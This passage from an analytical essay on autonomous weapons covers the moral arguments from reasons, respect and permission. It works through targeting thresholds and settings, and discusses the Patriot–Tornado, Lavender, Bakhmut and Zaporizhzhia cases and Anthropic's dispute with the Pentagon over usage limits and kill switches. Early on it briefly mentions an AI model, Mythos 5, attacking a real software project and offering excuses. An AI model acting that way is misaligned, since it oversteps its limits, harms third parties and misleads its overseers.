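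The second premise depends on what it takes to act for a reason. One common view requires a belief and a desire, while another requires seeing some fact as counting in favour of the act. Purves and colleagues think machines can meet neither requirement. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests a more generous view by arguing that a useful military robot would have to respond appropriately to blame. Language models can also state reasons for what they do, though the reasons Mythos 5 gave for attacking a real software project read more like excuses. Purves and colleagues could reply that nothing matters to such a machine, whatever it writes. That may be true, but the reply rests on the same contested view of minds as their first argument.

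Purves and colleagues claim only that there is a pro tanto reason against using autonomous weapons, which might be outweighed if, for example, the weapons proved significantly better than soldiers morally. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill 100 people in a campaign and machines would kill 60. Saving 40 lives might well justify using the machines. But Purves and colleagues don't say how strong this reason is, so it is unclear whether saving 40 people would be enough, or whether saving four would. Anyone who accepted both their argument and Arkin's predictions could still side with Arkin.

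Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, would prefer a machine to ordinary troops, even if those troops would probably act well. Soldiers don't always act for the right reasons, and some act from hatred, whereas a machine can't act for the wrong reasons because it doesn't act for reasons at all.

A person under attack may care much less about the attacker's reasons than about surviving. Some people in Pakistan's tribal areas reportedly preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army did much more damage. Their preference suggests what people in danger worry about most, though it wasn't consent, since nobody offered them the option of being left alone. Reasons may matter more afterwards. A widow has grounds for a special kind of anger if she learns that a soldier killed her husband out of racial hatred. But if she could have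 chosen beforehand who would attack his position, she would presumably have chosen whoever was least likely to kill him.

### The reasons of commanders, and of mines

A simpler reply to Purves and colleagues is that the commander who sends the weapon does have reasons. Dombrovszki thinks that is enough, because the chain of command already places most of the responsibility on commanders. He adds that the machine's resemblance to a sociopath is deliberate, since armies want it to follow orders precisely. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz report Deane Baker's similar view that autonomous weapons reflect the intentions of the people who use them.

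Familiar weapons have no reasons for killing either. Nobody minds this about a bomb, because the pilot has reasons. A missile officer may fire at coordinates hundreds of kilometres away without knowing who is there. Mines are a harder comparison, since the person who lays one doesn't know who will step on it, or when.

Purves and colleagues discuss a mine that can tell soldiers from civilians. They concede that their argument raises an objection to this mine that doesn't apply to an ordinary one, because only this mine chooses whom to kill. They also accept that it would be a moral improvement, since ordinary mines kill civilians. That verdict is right, but the argument still has the awkward implication that giving a weapon the ability to spare a child introduces a new moral objection, even if the benefit far outweighs it.

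Heller uses older weapons and tactics to argue that autonomous weapons are less of a break with the past than critics suppose. One example is the CAPTOR, an American naval mine that waited on the seabed and launched a torpedo at passing submarines. Another is "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into a place where the enemy might be hiding without having seen anyone. Schwarz and Renic respond that newer systems identify targets using a much broader set of criteria than the CAPTOR did, and that a soldier using reconnaissance by fire still understands what it means to kill someone. Their second point is weaker than their first, because a commander who launches an autonomous weapon understands that too.

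How well the commander's reasons cover a death depends on how specific they are. If she sends a weapon against one command post for the next ten minutes, she has reasons for killing the people in it. If she sends it into a town for a week to attack anyone carrying a rifle, she has reasons for killing fighters, but the weapon may also kill a farmer who carries one, whom she has no reason to kill. The objection from reasons therefore has little force in the first case and a good deal in the second, where her advance judgement was inadequate for much the same reason.

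### Driverless cars

Purves and colleagues noticed that their argument might also condemn driverless cars, which many people who dislike autonomous weapons look forward to. A driverless car whose brakes have failed may have to swerve towards one pedestrian or another, and it doesn't act for reasons any more than an autonomous weapon does.

They offer two differences between self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. People build cars for peaceful purposes, and a car will rarely have to choose whom to kill, while an autonomous weapon does so routinely. Dombrovszki finds neither difference convincing. He argues that a country defending itself also uses its weapons for a good purpose, and that only accidental killings of civilians should count in the comparison because combatants are legitimate targets.

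His second point doesn't address Purves and colleagues' objection. The racist soldier kills only legitimate targets, and they still think something is wrong. A clearer difference is that an autonomous weapon is meant to attack people, while a car that swerves isn't meant to hurt anyone. It seems reasonable to demand more of someone who intends to kill than of someone who is trying to avoid a death.

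The comparison with driverless cars is still a problem for Purves and colleagues. If the cars halved the number of road deaths, hardly anyone would want them banned just because they don't act for reasons. Purves and colleagues allow that their argument may count against cars as well, and suggest that perhaps no autonomous system could meet the standard for decisions about life and death. This isn't absurd, because their objection is a pro tanto reason, which can count against the cars and still be outweighed by the lives they save. But it would presumably be outweighed very easily in that case, and they would have to explain why it should be much harder to outweigh in war.

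### Respect for an enemy

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher best known for raising the problem of the responsibility gap, thinks that autonomous weapons disrespect the people they kill. He builds on a 1972 essay by Thomas Nagel, who argued that war is still a relation between persons and that a soldier may attack someone only because of something about that person, such as that he is fighting. The next step, as Madock (2024) explains in *Robot warfare*, is that a machine can't take part in such a relation because it can't recognise anyone as a person.

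The obvious reply is that the relation holds between the victim and the officer who launched the weapon. Sparrow acknowledges the force of this reply, but he has a further argument that doesn't depend on the machine's abilities. Convention partly determines what counts as respect. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, but most people see it as an insult to his humanity, and armies treat it as a crime. Sparrow thinks the widespread revulsion at killer robots shows that using one expresses similar contempt.

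However, revulsion is a weak basis for objecting to machine killing. Some of it may come from a belief that robots will kill the wrong people, in which case better results should reduce it. It may also fade as people get used to the weapons, and on Sparrow's account the disrespect would then fade too.

*Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) would class autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, however carefully an army uses them. It accepts that this is hard to establish simply by arguing that a weapon can't spare civilians, since an army can lay even anti-personnel mines in fenced and marked fields. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that the usual examples of evil weapons, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to the people they hit, whereas a bullet from a robot hurts no more than one from a soldier. They add that a weapon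 that never hit a bystander would, in one clear sense, show more respect for people than most armies do now.

Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, made the idea of dignity more concrete. He argued that someone facing a human enemy can at least hope the enemy's humanity will make a difference, whereas a machine has no humanity to appeal to. Something like that humanity saved the girl with the goats. But many prisoners have begged for their lives and been killed anyway, often because their captors were angry or afraid.

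Scharre finds appeals to dignity unconvincing. In a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, he says that war has no tradition of granting enemies a dignified death. Deaths by artillery and fire have never been dignified. Renic and Schwarz respond that the indignity lies in how an autonomous weapon selects its target, regardless of what the missile does to the body. They think people should be safe from attack by systems that can't properly weigh their moral worth. That answers Scharre, but it leaves open how much risk a person should accept to have a human make that judgement.

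Madock tries to refute such arguments with a thought experiment in which nations settle a dispute by sending robots to fight each other in an empty zone. He thinks this war must be permissible because nobody dies, but that the arguments from respect and from reasons still imply it is wrong. That doesn't follow, because both arguments are about killing people and these robots kill none. He is more persuasive when he says that preventing death and suffering matters most in war, though someone who claims only a pro tanto reason against machine killing could agree.

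### Permission to kill

Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped write the original argument about reasons, admit that the argument "cuts both ways", since a machine can't act for bad reasons either. They try to repair it by asking why soldiers are permitted to kill each other.

Ordinarily, everyone has a right not to be attacked. On the traditional view, soldiers on both sides of a war have the same permission to kill, even though at most one side has a just cause. Skerker and colleagues explain this as a kind of contract. Soldiers have a duty to protect their own country, which they could not do if enemy soldiers kept their full right not to be attacked. Anyone who enlists therefore gives up part of that right to enemy soldiers, who give up the same part in return.

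A person can make that exchange only with someone capable of having duties, who must understand what a human life is worth. Skerker and colleagues think this requires a sense of one's own mortality and projects of one's own, and that machines have neither. A commander can't pass her permission on to a machine, any more than an executive can hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. It follows that a machine wrongs every soldier it kills, even if it complies fully with the law.

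This account improves on the earlier argument because it requires only the ability to act for moral reasons. A soldier who kills out of hatred has that ability, even if he doesn't use it well. The account also explains why a rifle raises no difficulty, since the soldier chooses the target.

Skerker and colleagues consider the objection that a weapon is either a tool, in which case its user does the killing, or so sophisticated that it is a moral agent and can receive permission like anyone else. They accept the point about simple weapons. For advanced ones, they describe a middle case, a machine that obeys the law better than people do because it makes fewer factual mistakes and reacts faster, but still doesn't understand what a life is worth.

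Such a machine seems possible. But their answer implies that their objection applies to a machine that carefully tells soldiers from civilians and not to a crude device that fires at anything that moves, because the crude device is only a tool. An army could then meet the objection by making its weapons less able to tell the two groups apart. That is an odd result for an argument about respect, though they would no doubt object to the crude device on other grounds.

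The terms of the contract are also open to dispute. Nobody signs it, and Skerker and colleagues work out what soldiers would accept partly by asking what protects them from needless suffering. Soldiers who knew that machines were much better at noticing a surrender might agree to face machines. Skerker and colleagues also leave out conscripts, who make up a large part of many armies. Some philosophers deny that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have any permission to kill. The theory is offered mainly to explain why death by robot seems so offensive, though one of the three admits in a footnote that he doesn't find it worse than being killed by a terrorist.

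### Killing as a system

None of the arguments from reasons, respect and permission depends on machines getting worse results than soldiers. Renic and Schwarz doubt that machines would do better, because they think Arkin worries about the wrong kind of atrocity. Soldiers do murder civilians out of rage and fear, but some of the worst killing in history has been cold and organised, and Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons would encourage more of it.

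The psychologist Herbert Kelman identified three processes that weaken people's resistance to killing. The first is authorisation, in which people in charge order or approve the violence. The second is routinisation, which breaks the work into small tasks so that the moral question seldom comes up. The third is dehumanisation, which makes the victims seem less than human.

One of their examples is the Vietnam War, in which American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead. Troops came to treat almost anyone in a conical hat or loose dark clothes as a possible enemy, and a dead villager could raise the count as much as a dead guerrilla. An intelligence source said that people in the later American drone programme stopped using a target's name and thought of him as a "selector". Barack Obama said afterwards that the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had to impose reforms.

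Renic and Schwarz see the same processes in autonomous weapons. The software seems authoritative, so people are reluctant to question it. Automation gives them fewer chances to stop and think. The machine processes a person as a pattern of data that either matches a category or doesn't.

The history shows that organised killing is dangerous, but people did the killing in all of these cases. Many soldiers in Vietnam shot villagers they could see. Commanders had chosen a bad goal, the body count, and a machine given the same goal would be just as dangerous. A machine with a firm rule against shooting unarmed people might not have fired where frightened conscripts did. To show that autonomous weapons make things worse, Renic and Schwarz would need to compare machines and soldiers under the same orders.

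Their argument about who would use the weapons is stronger. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), from a group that campaigns on weapons law, warns that autonomous systems would let bad actors do more harm. A dictator who wants a village destroyed has to find soldiers willing to do it, and some may refuse, warn the villagers or later talk to a journalist. Arkin's governor might also stop a robot from carrying out the attack, but only if its rules included the right prohibition and nobody had since removed it.

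## The settings people choose and how they change who is killed

A weapon's owner can make it more dangerous to civilians without removing any prohibition, by changing an operating setting such as the threshold for attacking a target, the area the weapon searches or the number of civilian deaths its commander will accept. People choose these settings before the attack, often without knowing who will be there. Together, the settings determine much of what a drone crew watching the road would have judged on the spot.

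### One threshold and 1,000 people

In a hypothetical example, a weapon searches an area with 20 fighters and 980 civilians. Its operator can choose between two thresholds for flagging someone as a fighter. At the strict threshold, the software flags 80% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians. At the looser one, it flags 95% of the fighters and 5% of the civilians.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
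|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 | 4 | about 10 | 62% |
| Looser | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% |

The looser setting finds three more fighters and flags 39 more civilians, or 13 for each extra fighter. A decision-support system puts those people on a list for somebody to check, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks them.

The result is so lopsided because fighters are rare. One per cent of the civilians is almost ten people, while one per cent of the fighters is a fifth of a person. Loosening the threshold raises the share of fighters flagged by 15 percentage points, which adds three people. It raises the share of civilians flagged by only four points, but that adds 39. In general:

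civilians flagged ÷ fighters flagged = (civilians ÷ fighters) × (share of civilians flagged ÷ share of fighters flagged)

The last bracket describes the software, and the one before it describes the place, which here has 49 civilians for every fighter. If half of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same change of threshold would flag 75 more fighters and only 20 more civilians. A commander therefore can't tell from a product's accuracy figures alone how many civilians it will endanger.

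The same score also indicates a lower chance that someone is a fighter when fighters are rarer. Suppose engineers trained the model on images half of which showed fighters, and its scores are accurate for that mixture, so people who score 0.9 include nine fighters for every civilian. Among the 1,000 people, civilians outnumber fighters 49 to one, so those who score 0.9 would include nine fighters for every 49 civilians. Each would have a 9 ÷ 58, or about 16%, chance of being a fighter. An operator who read the score as 90% certainty would be badly wrong, even though the software was working as its makers intended.

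The strict setting can also lead to deaths, because the four fighters it misses may go on to kill people. If every flagged person dies, a commander could defend the looser setting as a way of saving lives only by believing that each of the three extra fighters it flags would otherwise kill at least 13 people. That might be true of men about to fire rockets into a crowded market, but it is unlikely to be true of a sentry.

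Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing a threshold when the score really is a probability:

attack only if p > H ÷ (G + H)

Here p is the probability that the person is a fighter, H is the harm done by killing a civilian, and G is the harm prevented by killing a fighter. If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a fighter go, the threshold is 9 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.9. A threshold of 0.6 implies that killing a civilian is only one and a half times as bad. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6, which made the man with the drainpipe a target, therefore cuts the relative weight given to a civilian's life to a sixth of what it was. The law requires treating people as civilians in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough.

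### Area and time limits

An operator can change these results without changing the threshold, by moving the boundary of the area where the weapon operates. Suppose a trench line holds 90 fighters and ten civilians, and a village of 1,000 civilians lies just behind it. A weapon on the strict setting, confined to the trenches, would flag 72 fighters and probably no civilians. Moving the boundary a kilometre further back to include the village would add about ten civilians and no fighters to those flagged.

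The time limit matters because a weapon that stays longer may look at the same person more than once. If it attacks as soon as a person's score crosses the threshold, each look adds another chance of a mistake. At the strict setting, a civilian has a 1% chance of being flagged on one look. If the errors are independent, this rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, over ten looks. The weapon would then flag all 20 fighters and about 94 of the 980 civilians, which is a worse result than the looser threshold produced in a single look.

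The errors wouldn't be independent in practice, because a man carrying a drainpipe looks much the same each time, so the real increase would be smaller. But a commander who extended a mission from ten minutes to two hours would still be loosening the weapon's standard, probably without thinking of it that way.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

A broad target profile can be deadly even when a person fires the weapon. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The crew of a Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

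The Ministry of Defence's published summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors. One is the criteria the Patriot's computer used to classify anti-radiation missiles. Its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, which made them so broad that a Tornado coming down to land fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, also mentioned the "wide classification criteria", along with rules of engagement that were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

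Broad criteria can make sense for a weapon that defends people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mistaken shot would kill two airmen and a real missile would kill ten soldiers. By the rule for thresholds, firing would save lives on average if more than 2 ÷ (10 + 2), or about 17%, of matching tracks were real missiles. But coalition aircraft were regularly flying home over Kuwait. If only one matching track in 100 was a missile, a battery that fired at all of them would kill 198 airmen to save ten soldiers. Narrowing the criteria to the missiles Iraq had would have removed some of the false matches, at the risk of missing a type nobody expected.

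The Patriot also had, in effect, a setting for uncertain cases, because its software counted the lack of a reply to an identification query as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show, so its crew had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft that couldn't identify itself. The battery could also query aircraft in only one of two possible codes, because nobody had loaded the other.

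The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning it was working alone without the full picture of the airspace. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence anyway. The inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had the full picture.

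The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Register (2004) quotes a description of them as "inexperienced US troops", but the inquiry found them fully trained, though mainly on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded they had followed existing procedures and rules. If so, a more disciplined crew would have made no difference, but tighter criteria or a rule requiring a few more seconds of tracking might have saved the Tornado. A Patriot also killed Nathan White, an American pilot returning to his aircraft carrier, in the same war.

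### Lavender and accepted civilian deaths

A setting can also fix how many bystanders an army will kill to reach one target. The most disputed example is the Israeli army's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the army had used AI to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) gives the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets. Both +972 and the Guardian relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officials.

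According to the passages that Longreads (2024) quotes from the investigation, early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. One source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. They knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking that a target was male would catch few mistakes if most of the people the system wrongly marked were men.

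The 10% figure must be closer to the share of people marked by Lavender who weren't militants, which would be about 3,700 out of 37,000. If it were the share of all civilians who were wrongly marked, Lavender would have produced some 200,000 false names in a territory of about two million people, far more than were on the list.

Those errors may have mattered less than another reported setting, the limit on civilian deaths. Fortune (2024) relays the magazine's claim that the army decided to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. With a 10% error rate, about ten of every 100 strikes would be aimed at the wrong person. With a limit of 15, the same 100 strikes could also kill up to 1,500 bystanders within the rules. A perfectly accurate list would have prevented the ten mistaken strikes, but the remaining strikes could still have killed most of the 1,500.

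The army also reportedly tended to bomb people at home, using other automated systems to determine when they had arrived. Some of its systems were often wrong about how many other people were there. If the software counts three people in a building that holds 30, a limit of 15 would not prevent the strike.

The Israeli army (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts connect existing intelligence (IDF, 2024). It says an entry in the database can't be the sole basis for attacking someone. A trained analyst must identify each target, another officer must approve it, and a commander must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. In its earlier reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

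Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, tries to reconcile the two versions. They conflict less than they appear to, because most of the army's statement describes what its procedures require, while the magazine's sources described what officers did in the first weeks of the war. Hurried officers may have skipped an independent examination that the procedures required, though a few anonymous sources can't establish how common that was. Even on the army's account, somebody had to choose which connections would put a person in the database, and analysts were presumably more likely to look at people who were in it.

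Later work has not settled the matter. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence research institute, judges that the army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody could fully check the magazine's claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes what seems to be operational data that the army had posted online, apparently by mistake, and that the group found in May 2024. The group concludes that forces broke the laws of war if they acted on the tools' output without enough scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result.

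### A drone set to kill everything near Bakhmut

A target profile can be so broad that it excludes nobody. In 2024, according to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut in a setting called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying the operators had no connection to the drones and no video from them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

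With those instructions, the share of civilians among the dead depends almost entirely on the share of civilians in the area. If only enemy soldiers were there, the drones could hardly kill a civilian, even with crude software. If the operators had released them over the 1,000 people in the earlier example, 98% of the potential victims would have been civilians. The operators made all the judgements when they drew the boundary and chose when to release the drones, and those judgements depended on knowing who was inside.

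Even where there are no civilians, this profile makes no exception for anyone who is hors de combat. It covers soldiers with their hands up, medics and the wounded as well as soldiers who are still fighting. The drones that checked the area afterwards could count bodies, but they couldn't show whether any of the dead had been trying to surrender.

The evidence for the attack is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. A weapon that sends back no video and keeps no operator's log also leaves very little to check. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and, according to another Small Wars Journal article, wants Ukraine to change its rules against fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack, so he has some reason to advertise what the drones can do. But it would be strange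 for him to make up a test that those rules appear to forbid.

One academic inferred that the test must have shown that keeping people involved was more effective, presumably because the army didn't repeat it. That doesn't follow, because Ukraine's own rules against such tests could also explain why there was no second one.

### What the Zaporizhzhia drone was set to attack, and what it hit

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

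Kramer (2026) gives the fullest account in a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and, once close, to choose its own target from the kinds of object it had learned to recognise, most likely propane tanks. Before reaching a target, it crashed into a wall and exploded.

Other accounts are less exact about this sequence. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) says the drone hit the petrol station itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) treats the propane tanks as the programmed target, but Kramer's sources only thought they were the most likely one. The difference matters because nothing in the published evidence indicates that the software selected any of the three people killed,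 while the headline "AI drone kills three civilians" suggests that it chose them or mistook them for something else.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly strong, but it comes from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets it out. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six were flying together, and none was transmitting. Investigators found a cheap Nvidia computer inside, with unencrypted terrain images and code that showed which objects it could recognise. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones of this kind, but the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

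If this account is right, people made the worst decisions before launch, when they chose a petrol station in a city and trained the drone to look for propane tanks. According to local air-defence officials, Russia has aimed these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. A petrol station can be a lawful target if it supplies an army, but nobody has reported that this one did. Better navigation would have taken the drone to the tanks, where the explosion might well have killed more people, so improving a weapon's accuracy helps civilians only if its owner has set it to attack something other than civilian targets.

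Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true, but the category corresponded to a specific place, and the operators could know that somebody would probably be buying petrol there that day without knowing who it would be.

### Changes made by the owner

If Kokhanovskyy is right, the Bakhmut drones became autonomous weapons when somebody switched them into another mode, and no one had to build or buy a new weapon. Small Wars Journal points out that armies are used to writing rules for equipment, buying it and then maintaining it, and that this system doesn't allow for software that greatly expands what the equipment can do a week later.

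Owners have good reasons to change settings quickly. A unit moving from open country into a town should shorten the time limit and narrow the target profile the same day, without waiting months for a review. The Patriot's owner could have saved two lives by tightening its criteria before the invasion. But a commander who is losing can use the same access to lower the threshold or raise the limit on civilian deaths.

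Such changes also tend to accumulate. Each may be too small to count as the "substantial" difference that triggers a new review under the Pentagon's directive, but three changes that each double the number of civilians flagged would together multiply it by eight. An army could guard against this by recording every change and comparing the current settings with those that reviewers first approved, not just with last week's.

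### Disabling a limit and disabling the system

People sometimes use "disable" for two changes with nearly opposite effects. Disabling a limit lets a working weapon do more, so a drone without its cap on expected casualties carries out attacks that the cap would have blocked. Disabling the whole system stops it from attacking, which protects the people it might have killed but exposes anyone who was relying on it for protection. A supplier or an enemy may be able to do either.

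The army could have shut down the Patriot battery, but its main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, and they would have lost that protection. The army could instead have forbidden the crew to fire at suspected anti-radiation missiles without approval from headquarters. That would probably have saved the Tornado while still letting the battery protect the troops. But if the missile had been real, the Patriot crew might have died waiting for an answer over the radio relay.

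Engineers say that a system "fails safe" if a fault leaves it in a harmless state, as when a lift's brakes clamp shut after its cable breaks. A weapon often has no state that is harmless to everyone. Whoever configures a drone has to decide in advance what it will do if it loses contact, and each option puts different people at risk:

| If the drone loses contact, it will | People at risk |
|---|---|
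| Carry on with the attack | Anyone who has surrendered or walked into the area since launch |
| Break off and fly home | Soldiers who were depending on the attack |
| Come down at once | Whoever is underneath |
| Circle until the link returns | Whoever is underneath if its power runs out first |

For a drone hunting people, breaking off the attack is usually the right choice, because killing a civilian can't be undone, while a fighter who escapes may be found later. The Pentagon's directive also allows a weapon to request instructions from its operator, but it can't do so while an enemy is jamming the radio. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have called them off even without jamming. A fuze that armed only once the software had found its target might have let the drone hit the wall without exploding. Some of the Russian drones did fail to explode, though it isn't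 clear whether anyone intended that.

Whether a setting is cautious or reckless can depend on where the weapon is used. If a ship's last-ditch gun holds fire whenever its software is unsure, the crew could be killed, because an incoming missile leaves no time to check again. Far out at sea, there may also be nobody else for the gun to hit.

A switch that only cuts the power is a poor safety device, because shutting everything down is especially risky once a weapon is in flight. The software that steers a guided bomb towards a building could also steer it into an empty field, and without that software the bomb simply falls. Kramer reports an argument that armies should in future be required to put AI in their weapons, because unguided bombs and shells can't respond to anything they might hit. The argument assumes that somebody has set the AI to spare people, which the operators in Zaporizhzhia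 evidently had not done.

Disabling a system can even remove a limit on attacks. Suppose a headquarters uses one program to suggest targets and another to warn when a hospital is nearby, and the second one fails. The safe response is to stop attacking until it works again, but staff under pressure may carry on from memory, and the strikes would then continue without the warnings. An army has to decide beforehand which of these its staff will do, and give them a slower way to check for hospitals that works without the software.

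## Who may alter or withdraw a military AI model: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The company that trains a military AI model may be able to change it or cut it off, which is a serious worry for a headquarters that depends on it. This worry reached court in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. One court has since struck down the declaration under one law, and another court has upheld the declaration under the other.

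Most of the public facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, relying largely on undisputed evidence.

### How a contract dispute became a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon already banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and Lin found that the Pentagon had not regarded these bans as a security risk. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

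In the autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The request for "all lawful uses" is broader than it sounds, because the main American limits on autonomous weapons are in the Pentagon's own directive, which the department can rewrite. A supplier that accepts the phrase therefore accepts uses that the department currently rules out but may later allow.

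Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wanted the exception for lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He wanted the exception for surveillance partly because he worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and partly because he thought existing law did not address what AI had made possible.

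In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, and raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

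Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day at 3:47 p.m., 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred companies that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even for non-military work. Formal designations under two statutes followed on 3 March, a step that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls unprecedented.

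### Three layers of protection

Lin describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. The first is training, through which Anthropic tries to make the model follow human values and intentions and refuse certain tasks. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's later ruling for the Pentagon, gives making biological or nuclear weapons as an example of such a task. The second is software that looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The third is the usage policy that customers agree to.

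The government version has weaker forms of the second and third:

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and refuse some tasks | Anthropic trains these models too, but tailors them to government work |
| Real-time software | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
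| Usage policy | Full set of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but still bans lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

Anthropic was willing to help an army fight. Its policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

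### Whether Anthropic had a kill switch

The government's written case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also thought the model might "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

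Anthropic gave the court evidence that it can't alter a model or shut it down once it has handed the model over to the Pentagon, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. If Anthropic could, the Pentagon would have good reason to be alarmed, because officers who had planned an evacuation with Claude's help might lose access to it halfway through. Anthropic also can't inspect the deployed model or read the Pentagon's prompts. The model's weights don't change after deployment, so it doesn't drift. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone approves it for use.

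Whether a supplier has a kill switch therefore depends on how the customer gets the model. Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* discusses a June 2026 government order that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two of its commercial models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply in time only by disabling the models for all customers. It did have a kill switch for those models, and it used the switch to comply with the order. A headquarters that relied on an ordinary commercial account would be exposed in much the way Michael feared.

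On Lin's findings, Claude Gov already met the White House's June requirement that no company be able to disable a military AI system.

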